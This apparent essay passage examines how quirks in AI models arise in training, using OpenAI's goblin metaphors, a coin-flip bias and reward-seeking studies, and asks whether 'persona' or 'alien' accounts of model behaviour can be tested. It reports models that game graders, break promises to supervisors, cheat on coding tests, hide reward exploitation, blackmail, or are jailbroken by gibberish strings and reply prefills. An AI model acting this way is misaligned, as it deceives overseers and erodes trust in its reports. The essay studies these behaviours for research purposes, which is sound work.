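The stories were already present in the base model, became common during supervised fine-tuning, and then more than doubled in rate because of reinforcement learning. The investigator could easily have missed them in the base model. If a quirk occurs in one reply out of 500, a sample of 200 replies will contain no case of it about two-thirds of the time. A claim that a quirk is absent from the base model therefore means little unless it includes the number of replies sampled.

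Next, the investigator searches the training examples. If 4% of the example replies about sourdough mention a grandmother's kitchen, the model probably just learned to mention one at that rate. A search for "grandmother" would miss "nana", so the investigator should also search by meaning. Finding nothing doesn't rule out the examples as the source, since the model may have picked up the quirk from examples that don't show it, through subliminal learning.

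To check whether the quirk raises the reward, the investigator collects many replies to the same prompt from the reinforcement learning run and compares the average scores of those with and without the quirk. If replies with the quirk score higher, the cause may be something else that tends to accompany it, such as warmth. A better check is to delete the mention of the grandmother from a reply, leave the rest alone and score it again.

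These steps show when the quirk grew and what could have caused it. To establish the cause, the developer has to repeat the training from the checkpoint before the increase, leaving out the suspected examples or reward.

### What the origin suggests

A quirk that is already common in the base model came from predicting text. This supports the persona reading if people or fictional characters behave the same way, although recent pretraining text also contains chatbot output. A quirk that first appears when the model is trained on example replies may imitate whoever wrote them. The alien reading gets the most support when a quirk first appears during reinforcement learning, which needs no written examples.

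Even then, the gain may be small, because reward can only strengthen behavior the model has tried, and its first attempts draw on what it learned from text, including the characters in that text.

Marks and colleagues give further reasons to expect training to reuse those characters. Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations, and it mostly rewards models for acting as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. Adapting an existing character is a simple way to do that. They compare this to evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones for different uses instead of growing new limbs. But they cite conflicting evidence on how much post-training can add. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also expect much larger post-training runs to leave more room for goals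 that belong to no persona.

An experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, shows how reward and a character trained earlier can both contribute to one behaviour. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained the model to follow a short constitution, which included a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through the reward training, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of these requests, compared with 82% for the model without that training. By the end, the rates were about the same.

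The models' written reasoning remained very different. The character-trained models argued before 92% of their harmful answers that their rules did not cover the request, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without character training did so before 34% of its harmful answers, and often seemed to treat the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. Written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what caused an answer, but the simplest interpretation is that the models learned the harmful behaviour from the reward, while their excuses came from the earlier training. People who break a rule they believe in often make similar excuses.

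### OpenAI's goblins

In April 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed history of its models' increasing use, starting with GPT-5.1, of goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes examples that users reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern in November 2025, when it investigated complaints that the model was overfamiliar. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI doesn't say what share of replies contained either word, so both words may still have been rare.

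After a larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings. In one of them, "Nerdy", the model had instructions to be a playful and "unapologetically nerdy" mentor. This setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a response from the other settings (66.7 ÷ 2.5, divided by 33.3 ÷ 97.5). Some of this difference may arise because people who choose a nerdy assistant ask more often about fantasy games.

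OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A reward with no such tendency would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives this percentage is 21, with the creature outputs scoring higher in 16. Chance alone would produce 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time.

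It is less clear which feature of the outputs earned the high rewards. A reward for playful writing should give playful outputs higher scores, and playful outputs probably contain more goblins. OpenAI concludes that it unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to creature metaphors, but the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the creatures from the effect of the playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "rascal" in the same outputs and scoring them again would have separated the two.

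The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy setting. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as creature words became more common with the prompt, they also became more common without it, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 2% to 6%, a rate of 0.02% without it would have risen to nearly 0.06%.

Later training could then amplify the habit, because developers reuse a model's outputs as example replies. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

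OpenAI retired the Nerdy setting in March, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once the setting was gone. GPT-5.5 never had the setting, but it had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy setting. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding tool, telling GPT-5.5 never to talk about such creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The changes to the reward and the data were sensible, but because OpenAI made both, a drop in creature mentions in later models would not show which change mattered more.

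### A fantasy-loving character or a scoring accident

The first reason to attribute the quirk to a character is its content. Programmers have long used small creatures to describe their machines. A commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post published the same week as OpenAI's account, quotes an early Unix manual in which a gnome deep in the system collects the characters you type. A nerdy mentor who calls a software bug a gremlin is a recognisable kind of person, and the quirk was most common when the prompt asked for that kind of person. The quirk also extended to several related creatures, which suggests a taste in imagery more than an attachment to one word. On this view, the reward made the Assistant more whimsical in general, and goblins appeared under other prompts because the same Assistant answers every user.

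The main evidence that the quirk was an accident is how it grew. Nobody asked for goblins, and a score meant for one style made them more common in conversations that hadn't requested that style. A person who loves fantasy would usually notice when a goblin doesn't suit the conversation. Pigeons and raccoons also don't fit a love of fantasy well, though they fit a general taste for mischievous animals. Once the model's outputs entered its own training data, the habit could grow without anything like a fondness for goblins.

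*The Persona Hierarchy Model* describes small open models fine-tuned on replies that always mention a goblin. One training prompt was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. The model trained with that line mentioned goblins at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher when given the line than when given other prompts. Averaged over three training prompts, the rate was 63.8% with the training prompt and 0.4% with other prompts. A verbal habit can therefore stay largely confined to the character it was trained into.

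The habit spread much further when the model had already learned it without any special prompt. After that first round of training, goblins appeared in 46.4% of replies under other prompts, and a second round under a persona prompt raised the figure to 68.0%. This supports OpenAI's suggestion that reusing the model's outputs could spread the habit, if some of the reused examples lacked the Nerdy prompt.

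These experiments taught the habit through example replies, whereas OpenAI's models learned it through reward. The 0.4% could still be a large relative rise from a rate near zero, so it need not conflict with the proportional increase that OpenAI saw. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a model learned to cheat on coding tasks under a prompt that described an expert programmer. It then cheated 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% of the time under one that told it not to, so habits learned from reward can appear outside the prompt they were learned under.

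The goblins are therefore human-like in content, but they came from a badly aimed reward. How the reward produced them is still unclear, and the coherence test could help to settle it. If the reward changed the character, other nerdy traits, such as puns and enthusiasm for the scientific method, should also have increased in replies without the Nerdy prompt. If only creature words increased, a learned verbal tic is the better explanation. OpenAI could measure this with its checkpoints, but it reports only the creature words in its account.

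### The coin flip in the user's turn

In the coin-flip experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the outcome it preferred even while writing the user's words, but its base model did not. This comparison places the quirk's origin in post-training, as with the goblins, but the quirk looks less like a direct result of reward. Post-training works on the Assistant's replies, and it is hard to see why a developer would reward a prediction about a user's coin.

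Much of the original text predictor remains after post-training, so post-trained models often continue ordinary text much as base models do, rather than speaking as the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a data file and completed the file. But some of the Assistant's preferences also affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, also without the conversation format, it changed the subject every time.

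Intermediate checkpoints and further prompts might distinguish the three explanations that Marks and colleagues offer, which the contrast with the base model can't do. The investigator could first check whether the coin bias grows in step with the preferences the Assistant shows in its own replies. If it does, the investigator could then vary what happens in the user's turn. If the Assistant's traits have spread to other characters, simulated users should also begin to state its opinions. If the model has learned to write stories in which events favor the Assistant, the weather and the buses should favor it too. Neither result would rule out that the network itself has acquired the preferences, because such a network might produce both.

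The coin flip shows why we shouldn't treat a post-training origin as a sign of an alien drive. Almost any decent person would also prefer a probability exercise to a plan to poison a city. But it is odd for that preference to affect a guess about how a coin landed. A person making that guess has no reason to favour the pleasant outcome, although wishful thinking is common.

### Siding with the grader

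Reward-seeking is a stronger candidate for an alien drive. A reward-seeking model acts on its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its work. A companion post to Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues' *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. The request appeared next to a stray block of data about a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answered 4.

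The grader usually rewards what the user wants, so ordinary behaviour can't show which of them a model is following. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what models believe. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos which implied that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. Stating these preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test or disbelieve the claim.

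The opposition between grader and users matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The measure compares how often the two copies show a feature *f*:

gap = logit R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

R is the rate of the feature, and logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader. The logit stops differences near 0% or 100% from looking misleadingly small.

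The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour over each of its three rivals grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps among the rivals changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents claimed.

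They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise: grader rewards completing the task | Breaks promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards task completion did not make it much more dishonest. Its behavior changed far more when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, which made it keep its promises. A developer who saw only that second copy might have thought the model trustworthy.

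Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed much less of this trend. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints all reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts. Whether a quirk appears to grow during training can therefore depend on how it is measured.

The evidence that reinforcement learning caused the change comes from one run, and the increase was clear in some coding tests but small or uncertain in others. The earliest checkpoint had already undergone some reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether the base model had the tendency. A second experiment helps because it compares models before and after a known intervention. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b with rewards that it could earn by tampering with tests. After that training, the average difference in the grader's favour on one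 feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

Reward-seeking fits the alien reading well, because training on scores could make a model seek high scores whatever text it had learned from. But human text also includes many students who write what the examiner wants. Reinforcement learning might have moved the Assistant towards that character, in which case the quirk would be human-like even though it emerged during that training. An eager employee is a poorer match, because such a person would give more weight to the company's leaders than to an automatic scorer. An investigator could test for the student character by checking whether the model shows such students' other habits, such as asking what will be on the test, when no score is at stake.

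### What outsiders cannot check

People outside a company can usually compare its released models, which may be enough to show which release a quirk first appeared in. LM Arena, for example, plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words in the website's own traffic. Finding the stage of training responsible is much harder, as *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* illustrates. It tested five GPT models through OpenAI's API just before the company published its explanation. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" ten times out of ten. The article took the scarcity of goblins as evidence that the quirk was not a side effect of training on human feedback, and leaned towards explaining it as a state that coding personas sometimes bring out.

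OpenAI's account soon pointed to a reward after all. The questions mostly asked for single words, while the quirk appeared in metaphors within longer answers, so questions that called for longer answers might have produced more goblins. Even those could not have revealed the reward, because an outsider can't rescore an output with the goblin removed, search the example replies or repeat the training without the Nerdy reward.

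Outsiders have to take much of OpenAI's detailed public explanation on trust. They can't verify the 76.2% or see how much higher the creature outputs scored. They also don't know whether people or another model did the scoring. Mother Jones attributes the preference to human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a reward signal, which could equally have come from a model. The goblins may reflect a human taste that training exaggerated if people gave the scores, but if a model gave them, we would also need to explain why it scored creature words higher.

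Companies also rarely release the base model along with the final one, and their older models are a poor substitute. Outsiders cannot confirm that GPT-5.4 is an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.5, and the two may differ in pretraining as well as post-training. The coin flip and o3 results also depended on access to models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released.

Open models allow independent tracing, at least on a smaller scale. Olmo 3's developers documented every stage of its training, so an investigator can look for a similar quirk in that model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it does so, then released it with its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Because the origin of that quirk is known, investigators can use the model to test how often their tracing methods are right.

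## Why classifying after the fact makes both readings hard to refute

Someone who already knows what a model did can usually explain it as either human-like or alien. When a model kept mentioning goblins, the human-like explanation was that a nerdy character would enjoy them, and the alien one was that a badly aimed reward would make the mentions more frequent. People gave both explanations after seeing the behavior. Both may still be right, but an explanation is weak evidence if its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily.

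### The unskilled author

Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C, and they consider three explanations. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong. The author may have been unable to write the character better, perhaps because they didn't know the boiling point. Or the sentence may have another purpose, such as hiding a message in the story's digits. In this analogy, the network is the author and the Assistant is the character. Only the third explanation would count against the persona selection model, and Marks and colleagues think that intention or lack of skill better explains the typical strange mistake.

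The distinction is reasonable, since a novelist's factual error doesn't show that the novel has no characters. But it means a strange mistake alone can hardly ever count against the persona selection model. An investigator would also have to show that the mistake had a function unrelated to the character. The number sequences in subliminal learning come close, because their digits carry information about the teacher's favourite animal, but there is no sign that the teacher wrote them to convey it.

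Marks and colleagues treat other oddities similarly. An automatic search can find near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests. They doubt that such a string makes compliance more likely for the Assistant character as the network represents it, so they accept that these attacks seem to conflict with their account. They answer that the strings exploit bugs in the network and distort its portrayal of the Assistant, much as getting an author drunk might change how a character in the story behaves.

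Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant explains all of a language model's behaviour or is the same in every context. They also allow that the network may learn new abilities in post-training, drop the character at times, or portray it badly. These qualifications are probably true, but they mean that inconsistent, new, out-of-character or clumsy behaviour can't count against the persona selection model without further argument. Marks and colleagues seem aware of the problem, since their open questions include which kinds of learning in post-training the persona selection model rules out.

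An appeal to the author's lack of skill is legitimate when there is separate evidence for it, and there is some for the gibberish strings. The search selects strings that make the reply begin with something like "Sure, here's". People often get a similar result without gibberish by writing such an opening into the model's reply themselves, which suggests that the opening causes much of the effect. If this explanation is right, a string should lose most of its power when the investigator keeps it in the prompt but starts the reply with a neutral phrase. If the string still worked, that would be evidence against the explanation.

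The evidence is less favourable for miscounted letters. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't know how many r's "strawberry" has. But the small models that Datta and colleagues studied contained the correct count and still gave the wrong answer, so the error doesn't look like simple ignorance. A supporter could say that the author knew the number and failed to write it down, but this is a new assumption that needs its own evidence.

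An explanation made after the fact is sometimes easy to check. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that training on insecure code made Qwen's coding model broadly misaligned, but not the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. A supporter of the persona reading might say that the ordinary model didn't recognise the security flaws, so it had no reason to infer a malicious author. The investigator can test this explanation by asking both models to find the flaws. If the ordinary model finds just as many, the explanation fails.

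### The mask

In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a model's visible behaviour as a mask over something that "isn't very human-like at all". They imagine a company training a model only on kind things people have said, and write that the model might move them to tears but its kindness would still be a performance. They also say that everyday helpfulness is "not in tension" with alien drives, and that a list of disturbing incidents looks just like what their theory predicts. No conduct can count against the alien reading if kind conduct is always treated as a mask and strange conduct as evidence of what is behind it.

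Part of this defence is sound, because pleasant replies are likely on both readings. But Yudkowsky and Soares also point to strange and high-pressure situations, so they must count sensible conduct there as evidence against the alien reading. One forum commenter gives such evidence, pointing out that Claude Opus 3 behaves as if it cares about human values in a surprisingly broad range of circumstances, including some far from its training.

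A supporter of the alien reading could answer that the mask covers more situations than expected. That answer needs separate evidence too, such as behavior that changes with who the model believes is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues found such evidence in a late checkpoint of o3, whose honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. But this shows only that the honesty was a performance, and the model behind it might still resemble an ambitious student.

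The alien reading is also hard to refute because it is vague. Yudkowsky and Soares think that ChatGPT probably pursues a mixture of things too peculiar for anyone to guess. That may be true, but almost any unwanted behaviour would fit this description. In a forum discussion of emergent misalignment, one commenter said he would have predicted that kind of thing five years earlier, because he had always expected training to generalise in unpredictable and unwanted ways. Another replied that the affected models behaved like cartoon villains, which is hardly alien or inscrutable.

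How the two commenters describe the result decides which reading it supports. Suppose, to invent an example, that the alien reading gives a 95% probability to some unwanted effect, spread evenly over 50 kinds, one of which is cartoon villainy. The persona reading gives 60%, half of it to cartoon villainy. If we record the result as "an unwanted effect", it favours the alien reading by 0.95 to 0.6, or about 1.6 to 1. If we record it as "cartoon villainy", it favours the persona reading by 0.3 to 0.019, or about 16 to 1. The more specific description uses more of the evidence, so a supporter of the alien reading can't switch to the vaguer one after seeing the result.

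### One list of incidents, two classifications

The incidents on Yudkowsky and Soares's list include blackmail by an early version of Claude Opus 4, cheating on programming tasks, and antisemitic posts by Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go through the same six headings and call every one "distinctly human, not alien". They point out, in Grok's case, that Hitler was a real person. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that only explains data after the fact.

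Barnett and colleagues compare the mask defence to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker could be planning to poison everyone, but this is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. The analogy is a good argument against treating something as likely just because it is possible. It is a weaker reason to trust a model's pleasantness, because we know a lot about people who share food, and nobody has trained the coworker to seem generous. A salesperson who brings cookies to a client would be a closer comparison, because the cookies are probably safe but the client can learn little from them about how the salesperson feels.

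The reclassification is also open to Barnett and colleagues' charge. People have blackmailed, cheated, flattered and hated one another throughout history, so nearly any harmful act will have a human precedent if we describe it broadly enough. Barnett and colleagues set aside the strange replies that models give to deliberately hostile prompts, because future systems may not face inputs chosen to trip them up. This doesn't make those replies human-like, even if it is a good argument about future systems.

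Even a detailed description of some behaviours won't distinguish the two readings. Marks wrote in the LessWrong discussion that power-seeking and gaming evaluations could each come from a persona or from a drive outside any persona, and that it is hard to tell which. He was discussing a commenter's scenario in which long training on difficult tasks gradually distorts an honest assistant's identity. The commenter thought it would still be the same Assistant throughout. Marks asked whether this meant something descended from the Assistant that no longer resembled any persona in the training text.

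If a system developed from a persona but has since changed, a supporter of the persona reading could classify it by its origin and a supporter of the alien reading by what it is now, even if they agree on everything they observed. They need to define "persona" first. If a persona is a character that the model learned from text, a system that no longer resembles any such character supports the alien reading, even though it developed from one.

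### Whether the opposite result would also have counted

In the same discussion, a critic wrote that for most of the evidence in the persona selection paper, Marks could have told an equally plausible story if the results had gone the other way. For example, if training on insecure code had not made models malicious, Marks could have said that secure code is hard to write and most people who get it wrong mean well, so the persona selection model correctly predicts that the Assistant stays decent. The critic wanted surprising predictions made beforehand.

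Marks replied that the training code doesn't look like the work of well-meaning beginners, because it includes a security flaw for no apparent reason. He would not have treated the absence of malice as strong evidence against his view, but he said it would be "insane" to treat it as evidence in favour. He gave the archaic bird names as a cleaner case, since people who use them are plainly more likely to be from the nineteenth century than people who don't.

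The critic was only partly persuaded. Many ordinary programmers leave databases open to attack, and some give every user full access to a file just to make an error message disappear. Malicious programmers are rare, so most insecure code comes from people who mean no harm. On this argument, a model that stayed harmless 99% of the time would have fitted the persona selection model, while the malice that researchers found would count against it. The critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain both ways, because that would require a large modern subculture devoted to outdated bird names, which seemed unlikely.

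Marks estimated that about a sixth of the examples give every user full access to a file, though the user didn't ask for this. In another example, which he picked at random, the user wants help with a medical records app, and the reply loads the user's insurance data with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The model writes only a few lines in each example, and those lines always contain a flaw. Marks also repeated that malice only has to become more common than it was before fine-tuning.

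A small calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that before training, the network gives the Assistant a 1% chance of being malicious, 9% of being careless and 90% of being competent. Suppose a malicious programmer inserts a flaw half the time, a careless one 10% of the time and a competent one 0.1% of the time. After one flawed example, the probabilities are 34% for malicious, 60% for careless and 6% for competent. Carelessness is still the most likely explanation, as the critic said, but malice is far more likely than before, as Marks said. After three flawed examples in a row, the probability of malice is 93%, because a careless programmer would probably have written something safe by then.

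The calculation supports Marks on the direction of the change but is much worse at predicting its size. If training worked exactly like this kind of inference, thousands of flawed examples would have made the model malicious almost every time, yet most of GPT-4o's replies were not misaligned. A supporter can reasonably reply that training only roughly resembles this kind of inference. But until someone specifies how closely, a rate of 2% and a rate of 90% would both seem to fit.

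Marks also said he had been sceptical of the persona view until emergent misalignment helped to change his mind. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects that he collected evidence for a conclusion he had already reached. It doesn't fully answer the critic, who thought the opposite result would have persuaded Marks just as well, because only a prediction written down beforehand could settle that.

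Another finding about emergent misalignment shows how easily people can attribute an effect to a model's character when the effect comes mostly from something else. Researchers had reported that a few good examples quickly restored a misaligned model's good conduct, and one commenter listed this among the lessons of the persona research. That reading is plausible, since an ordinary helpful character might well be easy to return to. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in the length of the training replies largely explained the quick recovery. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the meaning, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

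### Averaging over auxiliary assumptions

The unskilled author and the mask are both auxiliary assumptions. A reading's probability for a result has to be an average over the assumptions that its supporter might make, weighted by how plausible each one was before the test:

P(result | reading) = Σ P(assumption | reading) × P(result | reading and assumption)

Suppose a user's message to the cooking assistant implies, without saying so, that the user is rushing to finish a restaurant order. The investigator wants to know whether the grandmother stories stop. On the persona reading, a considerate character would drop them, provided that the network notices the rush. Suppose the probability that the stories stop is 0.8 if the network notices and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that the two possibilities are equally likely. The persona reading's probability is then:

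0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

If the same result has a probability of 0.2 under the alien reading, the likelihood ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.2 = 2.25. A supporter who sees the stories stop and assumes the network noticed will claim a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.

The error is worse if the supporter would have switched assumptions after the other result. The correct ratio when the stories continue is 0.55 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.69, which favours the alien reading. But a supporter who now assumes that the network missed the rush will calculate 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1, so both outcomes will seem to support the persona reading. Under that reading, the supporter has given one outcome a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.9, but the two can't add up to more than 1.

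The excuse may still be correct. If the persona reading is true and the stories continue, the probability that the network missed the rush is 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or 82%, so the supporter is right to suspect it. But the persona reading still becomes less likely, falling from 50% to about 41%.

Independent evidence changes the weights. Before the test, the investigator could show the network similar messages and ask whether the user is in a hurry. If it usually detects the hurry, so that the first assumption gets a weight of 95%, the average rises to 0.765 and the ratio to about 3.8, almost the full 4. If it detects the hurry only 5% of the time, the average falls to 0.135 and the ratio to about 0.7, which makes stories that stop slight evidence for the alien reading.

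The same calculation applies to the mask reading, where the uncertain assumption is that a situation is unusual enough for hidden drives to show. Someone who decides how unusual the situation was after seeing whether the model behaved strangely makes the same mistake.

How likely a result is under the rival reading matters just as much. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested classifiers that detect emotion from a model's internal numbers, and found they worked as well on base models as on assistants. It calls this "precisely PSM's prediction", because post-training should refine existing representations instead of building new ones. The result counts against the idea that assistants learn to represent emotion only in post-training. But Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect a base model to represent emotions, since it has to predict emotional people. Both readings make the result likely, so it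 does little to help us choose between them.

### When a rescue is acceptable

Scientists often save a theory by adding an assumption, and sometimes they are right to. In the 1840s, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position in 1846. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier made the same kind of assumption both times, and astronomers could tell which one was right only by looking for the planets.

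The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that an added assumption is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable. The assumption that Neptune existed met this standard because astronomers could look for the planet where it was predicted to be. The assumption that the ordinary Qwen model can't recognise security flaws also meets it, because anyone can check it. The assumption that the network has a bug doesn't meet it unless someone says what else the bug should cause.

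In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos judged a whole series of changes to a theory rather than each change alone. Scientists protect their central claims by adjusting the assumptions around them. The series is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain results that others have already found.

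The persona selection model has some successes of this kind. Marks and colleagues recommended adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. According to them, *Alignment Pretraining* found that more descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour in pretraining made the finished assistant behave better or worse. Marks said the original draft of their paper was complete before that study came out. This is only limited support for the persona selection model, because Anthropic had already trained models on such stories and the alien reading is also consistent with training improving a model's behaviour.

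Yudkowsky's response to emergent misalignment shows how a core belief can survive a surprising result. The blogger thezvi, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, quotes him as saying "I wouldn't have called this outcome". Yudkowsky thought the finding might be the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested a model's good qualities are tied together. He also said it didn't change the final outcome he expects. A belief about superintelligence can reasonably survive a finding about GPT-4o, but the finding doesn't count in favour of the alien reading, because one of that reading's main supporters didn't expect it.

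*Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, argues that a theory deserves to be rescued only if it has a record of successful predictions that would have been very unlikely if the theory were false. Neither reading has enough of a record to justify many rescues. The bird-name result is the sort of success Meehl had in mind, since few other theories would lead anyone to expect the answer "38 states", but it would count for more if someone had predicted it from the persona reading in advance.

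### Predictions and forecasts made in advance

The most direct remedy is preregistration. Imai, an economist, describes its central idea as publicly registering the hypotheses, experimental design and statistical analysis before anyone knows the outcome. For a quirk, the investigator should also name the comparison group, state how probable each possible result is under each reading, and list the auxiliary assumptions with their weights and the plan for checking them. The investigator can still report unexpected patterns, as long as readers can tell them apart from the planned tests.

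The wording needs as much care as the numbers. A commenter on *Model Organisms* argued that a model that moves from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice hasn't become "broadly" misaligned, because both are forms of advice. The researchers considered the change quite significant and asked what the commenter would accept as a strong demonstration. That is the right question, but it should be asked before the experiment. The commenter did offer some predictions, including that base models would start giving misaligned answers after fewer training steps than assistants would.

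Expert forecasts can show whether a result was obvious. Before publishing their work on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans's account, quoted by thezvi, the real results seemed highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. When someone later wrote that the outcome was fairly straightforward, Evans could point to the survey. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it a "little survey" and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the result.

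Mixing in false results was a good precaution, because the respondents couldn't tell which ones they were supposed to find plausible. But the survey measured what researchers in general expected, not what the persona reading implies. A better survey for this dispute would ask supporters of each reading separately for their probabilities. If people who had studied the persona reading also found the malice surprising, that reading would deserve less credit for explaining it later.

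Investigators can then score the forecasts, commonly by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. When thezvi discussed follow-up experiments with Claude 3.7, the model gave an 85% chance that emergent misalignment would also appear in a base model. Researchers later found it there, so the forecast scores (1 − 0.85)² = 0.0225. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One success is little evidence, but a long series would show whether one reading's supporters predict better than the other's.

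That experiment also refuted some people's suggestion that fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o reverse its earlier safety training. This explanation was specific enough to refute because it implied that the effect shouldn't appear in a base model, which has had no safety training to reverse.

The forum post *emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* also tries to separate explanations. If models infer a role from their training data, more blatant violations in the data should lead to more misaligned answers. If fine-tuning just damages the model at random, the answers should show uniform noise. *Model Organisms* reports a result that fits the first prediction. Medical advice to eat a rusty nail caused significantly more misalignment than advice to take the wrong iron supplements. But evidence against random damage gives role inference little support, because many other explanations,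 including some that involve no role, also predict stronger effects from worse advice.

Investigators could test the persona reading with riskier predictions. Qureshi describes an experiment in which Evans's team trained a model on data that included 90 harmless biographical facts that fitted Hitler, such as a favourite soup and composer. The model began to identify as him. An investigator could repeat this with 20 less famous people and record beforehand which of their opinions and habits should appear in unrelated conversations. Correct answers to biographical questions wouldn't be enough, since the model might just be recalling facts that belong together.

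### Blind classification

Predictions don't help if people can't agree on what counts as human-like. Yudkowsky and Soares classified all six of their cases as alien, Barnett and colleagues classified all six as human, and both groups knew which conclusion each label would support.

To avoid this, raters should classify behaviours without knowing which theory a label favours or where each behaviour came from. The investigator can mix the model's behaviour with that of real people and fictional characters, and rewrite all the descriptions in the same style. If raters call a third of the real people's behaviour alien, their standard for "human-like" is too strict.

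Different people should rate a quirk's content and its mechanism. The content rater should see what the model said but not that a machine said it. A promise to deliver goods while wearing a navy blue blazer would then look like an ordinary remark by a shop assistant. The mechanism rater should see what makes the behaviour appear and disappear, but not the model's words. A habit that depends on a customer's mood would look familiar to this rater, but one that depends on a space inside a word would not.

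The investigator can measure the raters' agreement with kappa, as in the comparison of people's and models' errors. If two raters each call 60% of the behaviours human-like and agree on 80% of them, kappa is about 0.58. If kappa is close to 0, the labels are too vague to test either reading. A high kappa shows that the raters apply the labels consistently, but they may still share a mistaken idea of what people are like.

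### Results that each reading should forbid

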